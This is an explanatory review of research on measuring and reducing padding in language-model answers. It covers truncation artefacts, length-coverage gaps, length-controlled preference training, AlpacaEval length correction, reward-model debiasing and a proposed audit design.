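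MinimalLM adds three safeguards. It prompts the model for a complete answer of about 200 words. It allows the boost only where a sentence or code block has ended and all brackets are closed. If an answer still reaches the 1,024-token limit, MinimalLM trims it to the last complete sentence.

Three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, answered 330 questions. An LLM judge, Phi-4, scored the answers from 1 to 10 and flagged any that were cut off or missed part of the request. A fixed rule also identified cut-off answers, and its results fully matched a human reading of 96 of them.

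| Method | Tokens saved | Cut off | Flagged as incomplete | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | – | 5.7% | 14.7% | 8.42 |
| Boost alone | 32.6% | 59.3% | 55.2% | 7.51 |
| Boost and gate | 19.8% | 0.3% | 21.7% | 8.22 |
| Instruction alone | 45.3% | 0.6% | 22.0% | 8.07 |
| Instruction and boost, no gate | 50.8% | 17.3% | 31.6% | 7.83 |
| Full method | 47.6% | 0.0% | 23.4% | 8.04 |

The boost alone cut token use by about a third but left most answers unfinished. When a user asked Mistral-7B for five examples of how politicians exploit a statistical fallacy, the answer stopped in the middle of the third example. With the full method, the model gave all five in 421 tokens, compared with 618 originally.

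The instruction alone saved nearly as many tokens as the full method, with a slightly higher score and only about six cut-off answers out of 990. The boost and gate helped most with Mistral-7B, which responded least to the instruction. They raised its token savings from 17.5% to 23.1%.

A fixed length target can also make answers longer. In a separate set of examples, Mistral-7B's answer to a mathematics question grew from 183 tokens to 260, a length retention of 142%.

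### Why similarity scores miss cut-off answers

The boost alone passed the researchers' test of similarity to the original answers. They used BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using numerical representations of their meaning, and decided in advance how far the score could fall. A cut-off answer does well on such a test because it exactly copies the start of the original, so all of its words match.

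In a companion paper, *Beyond Truncation*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) found that the boost left about half of each model's answers unchanged in their main test of 64 questions, which raised the average similarity. They also studied Mistral-7B's answers to 17 prompts. The boost shortened eight of these answers, cutting seven off mid-sentence. It removed none of the 12 repetitive sentences in the answers, and all 56 sentences it did remove contained new information.

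Any method that ends answers early saves tokens, so the researchers propose that an evaluator cut each original answer to the length of the new one and judge which is better. If the new answers are no better than the truncated ones, the method has shortened the answers without making them less verbose.

The full MinimalLM method beat truncation clearly at equal savings:

| Method | Score | Judged complete |
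|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 6.46 | 11% |
| Truncation, trimmed to the last full sentence | 6.82 | 40% |
| MinimalLM | 8.04 | 77% |

Trimming a cut-off answer gives it a proper ending but can't restore the missing content, so the result is a thinned answer. This is why the judge still found 60% of the trimmed answers incomplete.

### The old answer's content and the user's question

MinimalLM's answers kept 37% of the original content, compared with 58% for truncation. Both kept about 52% of the tokens, so the length-coverage gap was roughly +0.15 for MinimalLM and −0.06 for truncation. A developer who used only this gap would choose truncation, even though the judge rated far more of MinimalLM's answers as complete.

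The two results are compatible because they measure coverage of different things. Truncation keeps the beginning of the old answer, while the instruction in MinimalLM makes the model write a different answer that fits the space. For example, Alyosify and colleagues asked Mistral-7B what causes type 2 diabetes and how people can prevent and manage it. The original answer had 669 tokens and MinimalLM's had 407. The new answer left out advice to manage stress and quit smoking, but added age as a risk factor. Checking it against a list of points from the old answer would reveal the two omissions but not the addition.

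Additions also need checking. The new answer attributes about 30% of diabetes cases to genetic predisposition, a figure that isn't in the old one. A test for only the old claims would not detect an error in that figure.

It is less clear whether MinimalLM left out things that users had asked for. The judge flagged missing information in 22.9% of MinimalLM's answers, up from 12.6% for the original models. But it flagged missing parts too often, and its agreement with human readers (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.26 on these, compared with 0.97 on cut-off answers. The readers found none of 24 MinimalLM answers incomplete, compared with 16 of 24 from the boost alone, though zero failures in 24 is still consistent with a true failure rate of around 12%.

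A program can therefore check endings cheaply, while checking for missing parts takes human readers or a list of what each question requires.

### Automatic coverage checks can also fail

A claim list helps only if the program that matches claims to answers is accurate. *Beyond Truncation* describes a method, ELIDE, that is designed to remove only repetition. After each sentence, ELIDE uses a language-inference model to check whether the text already shown implies that sentence. If so, ELIDE hides the sentence from the reader.

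The researchers tried ELIDE on 670 prompts with three models. It hid less than 3% of the text and kept more of the content than truncation did, according to an automatic coverage measure. They then read 936 of the hidden sentences in context and found that hiding them had harmed the answer in 59% of cases. In a list of names, for instance, "It is a unisex name" appeared after several entries, and ELIDE hid the later copies as repeats even though each was about a different name. ELIDE also hid the answer "The chemical symbol for sodium is Na" because it resembled the question.

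The coverage measure had the same flaw as ELIDE. It searched the whole new answer for each original sentence, so one surviving "It is a unisex name" could count as a match for all the hidden ones. A second LLM judge also rated about nine in ten of the harmful deletions as harmless. Each claim on a list should therefore name its subject, as in "Robin is a unisex name", so that a matching program can't confuse it with another.

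The researchers restricted a second version of ELIDE in several ways, such as comparing a list item only with text from the same item. About 10% of its deletions were still harmful, and it removed less than 1% of the text in the larger of two new tests. Only 2% to 6% of the sentences in ordinary answers restated earlier ones, so there was little repetition to remove. But telling the same three models to "Be concise" cut their answers by 36% to 50%, which is too much for removing repetition to explain. The researchers conclude that the models wrote different, smaller answers.

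### When a small wording rule removes half the claims

In *One Token Away from Collapse* (April 2026), Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used the length-coverage gap to study answers shortened by minor wording rules. They added a rule to each of 40 questions, such as "Do not use any commas in your response." Other rules banned the word "the" or bullet points. None of the eight rules limited length, yet most made answers much shorter.

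For eight of the questions, GPT-4o listed the claims in each model's ordinary answer and then looked for them in the answers written under the rules. This produced 192 pairs of answers and 3,355 checks of individual claims.

| Model | Length retention | Coverage of old claims | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.2% | 53.9% | +5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 57.4% | +3.6 |
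| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26.9% | 38.2% | −11.3 |
| All three | 49.0% | 49.8% | −0.8 |

Words and claims fell almost equally overall, so the models cut content as well as padding. Qwen's shortened answers lost 62% of the claims in its ordinary answers, but conveyed about 1.4 times as many of those claims per word as the ordinary answers did. A developer who looked only at density or the gap would rate Qwen best of the three, although it lost the most content.

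When bullet points were banned, answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of the claims in the ordinary answers. The researchers treat this as the clearest evidence of lost content, but the models may have replaced some of the old claims with new ones. Mistral's answers without bullet points were 5.5% longer than its ordinary answers but conveyed only 59% of the claims in those answers. One LLM judge rated them about 5% more comprehensive, and another about 3% less. If the missing claims had not been replaced, both ratings should have fallen sharply.

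A useful control is to have the model answer each question twice without any rule. Two ordinary answers to the same question rarely contain exactly the same claims, so the share of claims in one that also appear in the other shows how much the content varies even without a rule.

Human ratings suggest that much of the loss was real. Ten people with training in science or technology compared 960 pairs of answers without knowing which came from the restricted prompts. Their coverage ratings fell by 14% for Mistral, 23% for Llama and 41% for Qwen.

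The models could often write fuller answers without breaking the rules. When they answered freely and then rewrote the answer under a ban on commas or "the", the rewrite kept 59% to 96% of the original length, depending on the model. Answers written under the ban from the start were only 13% to 52% as long as the unrestricted ones. Qwen's ordinary explanation of vaccines, for example, had 402 words. When told to avoid "the", it wrote 323 words when rewriting that explanation but only 55 when starting from scratch. The researchers call this drop in length a failure of planning.

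In one experiment, researchers told models to leave out openers such as "Certainly!" and "Great question!", which should have saved a few words per answer. Qwen's average answer fell from 448 words to 113, and its comprehensiveness rating fell by 40%. Llama's rating fell by 18%. A developer who saw only the lower word count might conclude that the instruction had removed a lot of padding.

### Scoring answers separately or side by side

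An LLM judge can miss losses like these when it scores each answer separately. When GPT-4o-mini scored Llama's answers one at a time, the wording rules seemed to reduce quality by 3.5% on average, but the reduction was 23.4% when it compared the ordinary and restricted answers side by side. For the ban on bullet points, separate scoring found no reduction, while the paired comparison found 12.9%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues explain that a short answer can look good on its own because each sentence is clear and accurate, but its omissions become visible beside a fuller answer.

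Pairing may not explain the whole difference, because the judge's instructions also differed. The judge compared pairs only on comprehensiveness, but its separate scores averaged informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and a short answer can be as clear as a long one. A judge that sees two answers together may also reward the longer one for details the user doesn't need. A list of required claims avoids both problems because it sets the same standard for every answer.

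MinimalLM's average score was only 0.38 points below that of the original models, but the true loss may be larger because Phi-4 scored the answers individually.

The collapse study tested rules about wording, not attempts to control length. It shows that an answer can lose content for reasons unrelated to padding, but not how much content survives when developers control length during training.

### Length control during preference training

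Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, developed an early method for this. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, let *d* measure how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. Ordinary DPO adjusts the model to increase log σ(β*d*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) and a smaller β lets the model drift further from its starting point. Park and colleagues add a term for length:

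log σ(β*d* + α(*w* − *r*)),

where *w* and *r* are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers in tokens, and α sets the strength of the correction.

The new term is positive when the preferred answer is longer, which reduces that pair's influence on training, and it increases the influence of pairs whose preferred answer is shorter. With α = 0.01 and a difference of 50 tokens, a pair that favours the shorter answer has about 1.65 times as much influence at the start of training as one that favours the longer answer. Without the new term, the two would have equal influence.

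The researchers tested the method with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue. Yet ordinary DPO produced answers that were twice as long on average. With the correction, answers stayed much closer to their length before preference training.

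GPT-4 then compared 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the data. Among models with similar average lengths, those trained with the correction had win rates nearly 20% higher for dialogue and about 15% higher for summaries. These results show that the method can limit length without making answers less appealing to GPT-4, but not which claims remained. If GPT-4 penalizes padding, both D and T might beat P.

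Later studies of length control report similar evidence:

- *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports answers between 7.8% and 37.9% shorter than with ordinary DPO, and better results on two standard chatbot benchmarks.
- *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) claims that its shorter answers remain informative. The evidence is a length-controlled win rate of 53.37%, compared with a raw win rate of 47.58%.
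- *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports answer lengths, both kinds of win rate, and scores for conversation and for following instructions.

No published study appears to have fixed a list of claims and measured how many of them a model's answers cover before and after length-controlled preference training. It is therefore unknown how much of the text removed by this training was padding.

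### Studies that come close

*Reward Bias Substitution* includes the closest test of what a length penalty does to content. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. Answers became shorter, but the model also stated higher confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Scores on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the damage. The experiment didn't measure how many claims the shorter answers kept.

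*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) also comes close to this check. It counts claims after training on preference data balanced for length, and balancing increased the number of claims. But a count can't show whether the claims are the same ones as before, or whether they were needed to answer the question.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of claims and the share that were supported, before and after training for accuracy. The main reward was 1 if every claim in a long answer was supported and 0 otherwise, so each additional claim could reduce it to 0. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on two sets of questions. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the share supported.

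| Questions | Stage | Claims per answer | Supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (general topics) | Before | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 |
| | After | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 |
| FActScore (biographies) | Before | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| | After | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 |

Training sharply cut the number of claims in answers on both general topics and biographies. Answers on general topics lost about six supported claims each, while biographies gained about one, although the model also learned to refuse roughly 30% of the biography requests. The same fall in total claims can therefore mean that a model has dropped accurate information or that it has stopped making things up. The training was not intended to shorten answers and even included a penalty for too little information. This penalty was highest for an answer that met the request with no extra details, so D would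 receive it in full.

In one recent experiment, a length penalty made text denser. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event could be expressed in a longer or a shorter way, for example with or without an optional "that", and both counted as correct. When the researchers penalised length and let the model drift freely from its starting point, it came to choose the shorter version almost every time. This preference spread to other sentences with an optional "that" not seen in training.

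The model could save words here without losing content because the reward also depended on each sentence describing the event correctly. A reward model trained on preferences has no such requirement. The shorter wording may also be harder to read, since an optional "that" can help the reader. A paired test should therefore include a few human readers to check whether the denser answer is still clear.

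### A clinical model that stopped too soon

*Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation*, a clinical study from November 2026, shows how far an answer can deteriorate while its length barely changes. Abbas, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on worked medical cases, using example answers instead of preferences. They also added a term that raised the probability of the stop token once an answer passed 64 tokens, and tried it at three strengths.

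| Strength | Average tokens | Length reduction | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256.0 | – | 0.162 | 0.129 | 40.8% |
| 0.25 | 69.7 | 72.8% | 0.155 | 0.118 | 44.0% |
| 0.50 | 66.2 | 74.1% | 0.154 | 0.117 | 31.9% |
| 1.00 | 65.2 | 74.5% | 0.152 | 0.113 | 4.6% |

The three shortened models look almost identical in average length and in similarity to the reference answers, but their accuracy ranged from 44.0% to 4.6%. At the highest strength, most responses had only one or two tokens. These were presumably responses to the multiple-choice questions, because the researchers measured average length on a different set. If they had measured length and accuracy on the same questions, the problem would probably have shown up in the length figures.

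Abbas and colleagues infer from the steady similarity scores that the model had removed padding. But the scores were nearly as steady when accuracy collapsed, so they can't support that conclusion.

The improvement at the lowest strength is also hard to interpret. The original model's answers averaged 256.0 tokens, and the paper gives 256 tokens as its output limit in a sample case, so most of its answers were probably cut off. In the sample case, about a pregnant woman with painful bleeding, the original model was still listing possible causes when it reached the limit, while the adapted model gave the correct diagnosis in 68 tokens. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from finishing the answer instead of removing padding. The researchers also trained each version only once. A paired test needs complete original answers, because the adapted model may appear to have kept everything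 if the original model never reached its conclusion.

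## Judging whether a model's padding has been eliminated

Even a careful paired test covers only one change to one model on a chosen set of questions. "We have eliminated padding" is a broader claim, and developers can mean at least three things by it.

| Claim | What changed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Length no longer affects the score | The formula for comparing models | Scores barely move when a model receives instructions to be wordier or briefer |
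| The model's answers are shorter | The answers | Length, padding share and coverage on the same questions, before and after |
| Training no longer rewards padding | The reward | The reward model prefers useful text to padding at equal length, and padding doesn't return with more training |

Any of these can be true without the others. A developer can correct a score without changing the model, or shorten answers with a prompt while the reward model still rewards padding. Correcting the reward model may not help at first, because a model that has already learned to pad can keep doing so.

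### Removing length from the score

The AlpacaEval benchmark compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Wordiness strongly affects this rate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

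Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

probability of winning = logistic(*M* + φ × tanh(*d*/*s*) + *I*),

where logistic is the function written as σ in the DPO formula. *M* is the difference in overall strength between the tested model and the baseline, and *I* adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The middle term is the effect of length. In it, *d* is the tested answer's length minus the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word matters less once an answer is already much longer.

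After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted win probabilities over all instructions. The result, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose *M* is −0.4, *I* is 0, φ is 0.8 and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, so the predicted probability of winning is logistic(0.21), or 55%. Setting the term to zero gives logistic(−0.4), or 40%. Both calculations are for the same answer, with whatever padding it contains.

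The same thing happened on the real leaderboard. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters, rose from 29.0% to 40.4% and overtook it, even though both models' answers were unchanged.

The correction makes the score less sensitive to length. After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% under the concise instruction and 51.6% under the detailed one. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison covered only 38 models, and the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

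But the regression includes only the number of extra words, not their content. One 39-word answer to the egg question might contain 26 words of filler, and another might contain 26 words of useful advice about altitude and egg size. Compared with the same baseline answer, both have the same *d* and so receive the same correction. The correction therefore removes some credit for useful detail along with the credit for padding.

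The length-controlled win rate can also reward cut-off answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, leaving intact those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that longer answers would have won. Limiting the size of φ reduced the rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate. A simpler correction, which gives equal weight to answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, did much worse, with the same truncation producing a gain of 40.8 points.

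### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues match answers by length before judging them instead of correcting the verdicts afterwards. Their method comes from a theory of why judges prefer long answers, which divides an answer's quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is the probability that a judge will accept the answer. It covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and by definition doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which the researchers measure with conditional entropy and expect to grow with length.

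The researchers tested this theory with the copy-paste and verbose answers described earlier. Pasting adds no information, so they attribute the pasted answers' losses to reduced desirability. The verbose answers were full of trivia and had about the same entropy as ordinary answers, so they explain those losses the same way.

The copy-paste result is awkward for the theory. Pasting changes only how many times the text appears, so if it reduces desirability, then desirability does depend on length, at least when the extra text is padding. The researchers also infer desirability from the win rate instead of measuring it separately, so the theory can accommodate almost any answer that loses despite high entropy.

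The verbose result also shows that conditional entropy doesn't measure useful information. If it did, answers full of trivia should have scored lower than ordinary ones. Deliberately illogical and biased answers also had similar entropy. Entropy may capture how varied a text is, but varied text can still be irrelevant to what the reader needs.

The researchers' own figures for answers of different lengths support the same conclusion. They had GPT-4 answer every AlpacaEval instruction in each of five length ranges, then compared each set with the original GPT-4 answers.

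| Requested words | Average words | Average entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Entropy, win rate and word count all rise across the first four rows, so word count might predict the win rate as well as entropy does. In the last row, entropy rises again but the win rate falls. A fairer test of entropy would compare answers of equal length that contain different numbers of required claims.

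These five sets of answers became the references for AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a reference from the same length range. For example, it compares a 300-word answer with a reference of 200 to 400 words.

Hu and colleagues had 25 people from the technology industry judge the same pairs as the LLM judge. For three styles of GPT-4 answer, the AdapAlpaca win rate was within about one percentage point of the human win rate. On ordinary AlpacaEval pairs, where lengths differed, people preferred the concise answers 10.8% of the time, while the length-controlled win rate was 35.2%. There is no reason for these two figures to match, because the length-controlled rate estimates what would happen if the answers were equally long, and the people were comparing answers of unequal length. The researchers nevertheless treat the gap as a flaw in length control.

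AdapAlpaca also has weaknesses as a test of padding. Its length ranges are wide enough to pair a 205-word answer with a 395-word one. When GPT-4 must write at least 800 words in answer to a simple question, its reference answer may be padded, so an equally padded answer could win half of its comparisons with such references.

The researchers used both benchmarks to study TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO.

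| Model size | Average length before and after | Gain on AlpacaEval (points) | Gain on AdapAlpaca (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 4.73 | 3.20 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 6.47 | 5.10 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 8.33 | 6.96 |

Training made answers 39% to 45% longer. Between 68% and 84% of the gain in win rate remained when answers were compared with references of similar length, so length doesn't account for all of it. The other 16% to 32% is only a rough estimate of the effect of length, because many of the longer answers probably moved up a length range and were compared with a different reference. The figures also don't measure how many of the roughly 80 extra words were padding.

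### When padding looks informative

Giving a judge answers of equal length may not stop it from favouring text that merely looks informative. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge answers to questions about images. In one example, a user asks for the name of a park that the image doesn't show. One answer correctly says the name isn't visible, while the other invents a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

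The researchers define informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. They had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative without seeing the image. The bias score is then

accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when they preferred the less informative one.

GPT-4o judged correctly 85.3% of the time in the first case and 26.3% in the second, a bias of 59.0 points. The researchers then kept only pairs of nearly equal length.

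| Judge | Bias in all pairs (points) | Bias in pairs of similar length (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 |

Most of the bias remained. The judges were older models and the task involved images, so the figures may not apply to current judges of text. The misleading answers were also often wrong rather than padded. Still, the study identifies a kind of padding that length control could easily miss. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that text judges favour vague answers over specific ones of similar length. A model trained to score well with such judges within a fixed length could replace useful text with impressive but unnecessary detail.

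### Verbosity settings and default answers

Developers can shorten answers without retraining a model. OpenAI's help page on response length lists token caps, verbosity settings, clear instructions, examples and stop sequences, which are strings of text that end the answer when the model writes them. A cap or a badly chosen stop sequence can cut an answer off, while a model told to be brief is more likely to leave out useful detail.

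OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, for a model released in late 2025, recommends clear and concrete length limits. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes a text.verbosity setting that defaults to medium, and suggests low as a better starting point for concise answers.

The models described in the 2026 guides are not concise by default. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed, formatted responses and may repeat phrases across sessions. The guide offers a prompt that bans stock phrases and closing summaries, such as those beginning "In short". It also reports that the model did better on several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens. The lower token count isn't evidence of less padding, because output tokens usually include reasoning that the user doesn't see.

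Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that the model's answers are longer by default than those of earlier Opus models. Lowering the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, doesn't reliably shorten the visible answer. Anthropic recommends asking for brevity explicitly and describes a short instruction as effective. For reports and other documents, the suggested wording includes "do not pad with filler sections, redundant summaries, or boilerplate".

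Anthropic also found Opus 5's responses "lengthier and more detailed than is desirable" in multi-turn tests of its safeguards. That remark may be more about safety than padding, since extra detail on a dangerous subject can be harmful. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists several differences between Opus 5 and the newer Claude Opus 5.5, and response length isn't among them. This suggests that the default length didn't change enough to need new advice, but it isn't a measurement of length.

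None of this guidance gives a padding share or a coverage figure, and a longer default answer may contain more information that the reader needs. But a company has little reason to publish an instruction against filler and redundant summaries unless its model sometimes produces them. YapBench's results are also consistent with padding persisting, since they showed no fall in excess length among newer models.

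An adjustable setting shows that a developer can control length, but not that padding is gone. People who never change the setting still get the default answers. A lower setting may also remove useful text. For example, one of Anthropic's suggested instructions is to keep disclaimers and caveats short. Following it could save the reader time or remove a warning that matters. To find out, a developer would have to compare what the answers cover at each setting.

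### Reward models corrected for length

If preference training taught a model to pad, a lasting solution probably has to change what the training rewards. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a reward model to predict human preferences while ignoring which answer is longer. The goal is to maximise

*I*(preference; answers) − λ × *I*(preference; length label).

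Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, "preference" is the reward model's prediction, and the length label records whether the preferred answer is the longer one. A larger λ puts more weight on ignoring length. The researchers can't calculate these quantities exactly, so they estimate them during training:

1. The reward model converts both answers into internal numerical representations.
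2. A small classifier uses the difference between the representations to guess whether the preferred answer is the longer one.
3. The reward model learns to predict the human preference while making the classifier's guesses less informative.

On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.533 with standard training to 0.468, the lowest among the methods compared but still far from zero. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with length would still account for 22% of the variation in reward, down from 28%.

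After the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with the new reward model, its answers to one set of questions averaged 679 tokens, down from 754, and won 54.3% of comparisons with the original model's answers. Average accuracy on nine other benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, although accuracy on a reading comprehension test fell from 66.5% to 62.0%. These are good results for a method of controlling length, but they don't show how much of the 75-token reduction was padding.

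*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* allows for a nonlinear relationship between length and reward. The method first trains an ordinary reward model, then a small second model that predicts the first model's rewards from length alone. It then trains the reward model further to make its rewards as unrelated as possible to these predictions. Before this correction, reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off. A flat penalty per token would therefore penalize long answers too much or short ones too little.

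The study checked how often its reward models, based on Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with human choices:

| Reward model | All pairs | People preferred the longer answer | People preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

The gap between the last two columns shrank from about 24 points to 8, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. After DPO training with labels from the corrected model, answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254. This is good evidence that the reward model relied less on length. But the shorter answer in a pair isn't always the less padded one, so the table doesn't show how the reward model scores padding.

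A zero correlation between reward and length wouldn't show that padding has been eliminated. A reward model that gave one point for each required claim and nothing for padding would still tend to favour longer answers, because answers with more claims usually need more words. A reward model that added a point for each word of padding and subtracted a point for each useful word would teach models to pad, yet its rewards would have no correlation with length if the amounts of padding and useful text varied independently and by the same amount. *Bias Fitting* also questions whether zero is the right target.

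The main experiments in both studies don't compare answers of equal length with different amounts of padding, which would be the most relevant test. Li and colleagues ran a similar test for formatting, adding misleading training examples in which bold text or a list was the only reason to prefer an answer. A standard reward model then chose the bold answers 89.0% of the time and the lists 92.5%, while the corrected model chose them 51.2% and 52.0% of the time.

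Researchers could test padding in much the same way, except that 50% would be a poor result. Bold text may make no difference to a reader, but padding wastes their time, so a good reward model should usually choose the answer without it.

### An invented audit

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 questions, each of which has three claims the answer must include. The model's answers average 39 words, half of which are padding, and convey 570 of the 600 claims. The developer then produces two new versions, X and Y.

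| | Original | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 39 | 20 | 20 |
| Padding share | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Words of padding | 19.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Other words | 19.5 | 18 | 10 |
| Required claims conveyed | 570 | 564 | 300 |
| Coverage | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Length-coverage gap | – | −0.43 | +0.01 |

Both versions cut average length by 49%, so both would pass a test that required answers to be at least 40% shorter. Only X removed padding selectively, with padding making up 17.5 of the 19 words it cut from an average answer. Y cut padding and useful text equally and lost almost half of the required claims.

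Half of what the user reads in Y's answers is still padding, although the developer could truthfully report that padding fell by about half, from an average of 19.5 words to 10. An audit should therefore report the padding share and coverage as well as the number of padding words.

X conveys six fewer claims than the original. Someone should read the affected answers, because a missing drug interaction matters more than a missing date. The developer should also decide before the test how large a loss is acceptable.

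Even if all six omissions are harmless, the results for X show only that about 90% of the padding disappeared, with little loss of content, on these questions and at these settings. They don't show how the developer achieved this. If X is the original model with a better prompt, the padding could return when another developer leaves the prompt out.

### What a full test would include

A test for elimination has to cover the model's answers, the reward behind them and what happens when training continues. It could have five parts:

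1. **Default settings.** Collect answers without a request for brevity and with every setting at its default. Then repeat the test at each verbosity setting, reporting the results separately.
2. **Short and detailed tasks.** Include questions that need one word, instructions that need a paragraph and problems that need several pages. On the detailed tasks, the model should write more without losing coverage or adding padding. A model that is brief about everything would do well on the short tasks and fail these.
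3. **Pairs with the same content.** Give the reward model two answers that convey the same claims, one with padding and one without. It should usually prefer the one without.
4. **Pairs with the same length.** Give it two equally long answers, one with a useful sentence and one with filler in its place. It should prefer the useful sentence, such as the advice about high altitude in the egg example, to the filler.
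5. **Further training.** Continue preference training with the corrected reward model, measuring the padding share and coverage at regular intervals. Train a second copy with an ordinary reward model for comparison.

The pairs should include several kinds of padding, such as recaps, empty hedges, irrelevant facts and impressive but unnecessary detail. Some should be kinds that the developer didn't use in training, because a reward model that has learned to penalise "Great question!" may still reward a needless paragraph of history. People should check that the sentences meant to be useful help answer the question and that the filler doesn't.

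If X's padding share stayed near 10% during the further training while the comparison copy's rose to 30%, that would be strong evidence that the corrected reward model had stopped encouraging padding. If both shares rose to 30%, X's low starting figure would have been temporary. If neither rose, the comparison would provide little evidence about the correction, because the ordinary reward model hadn't encouraged padding in this experiment either. Repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

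### "Eliminated" or "controlled"?

A workable standard is to call padding eliminated when preference training adds no measurable padding and the model's default answers contain no more of it than good human answers to the same questions, with no meaningful loss of coverage. Both results should hold on detailed tasks and after further training. It would be unreasonable to require that no reader ever find an unnecessary word, because editors disagree about what is padding and a sentence that one reader skips may be useful to another.

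The best argument that this standard can be met is that researchers can already change what reward models score highly. The corrected models described above depended less on length, and training with them produced shorter answers that judges still liked. Formatting bias fell almost to zero in a test where the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to remove. Padding is harder to define, but carefully matched pairs might allow a similar correction. So far, though, neither study has shown that a reward model scores useful text above padding of equal length, or that padding does not return as training continues, so it is too early to say that padding has been eliminated.

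Claiming that padding is "controlled" requires less evidence than claiming it has been eliminated. A developer has to show that a particular setting or prompt reliably reduces the padding share while preserving coverage, but doesn't have to show that the reward model has changed. The best support for this claim comes from methods developers already use. Instructions can cut length substantially, Anthropic reports that a short instruction works well, and human readers found nothing missing from a small sample of MinimalLM's answers. For someone who uses a chatbot through a well-designed product, control may be as good as elimination, because they would see the same answers.

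The difference matters because the padding could return if a developer forgets the prompt or setting, if a long conversation weakens its effect, or if a company trains its next model on unprompted answers from the current one.

The published evidence on current models is stronger for control over length than for control over padding. The companies' guides explain how to get shorter answers but don't report how many required claims those answers keep, so they don't show whether the advice removes padding or needed content.
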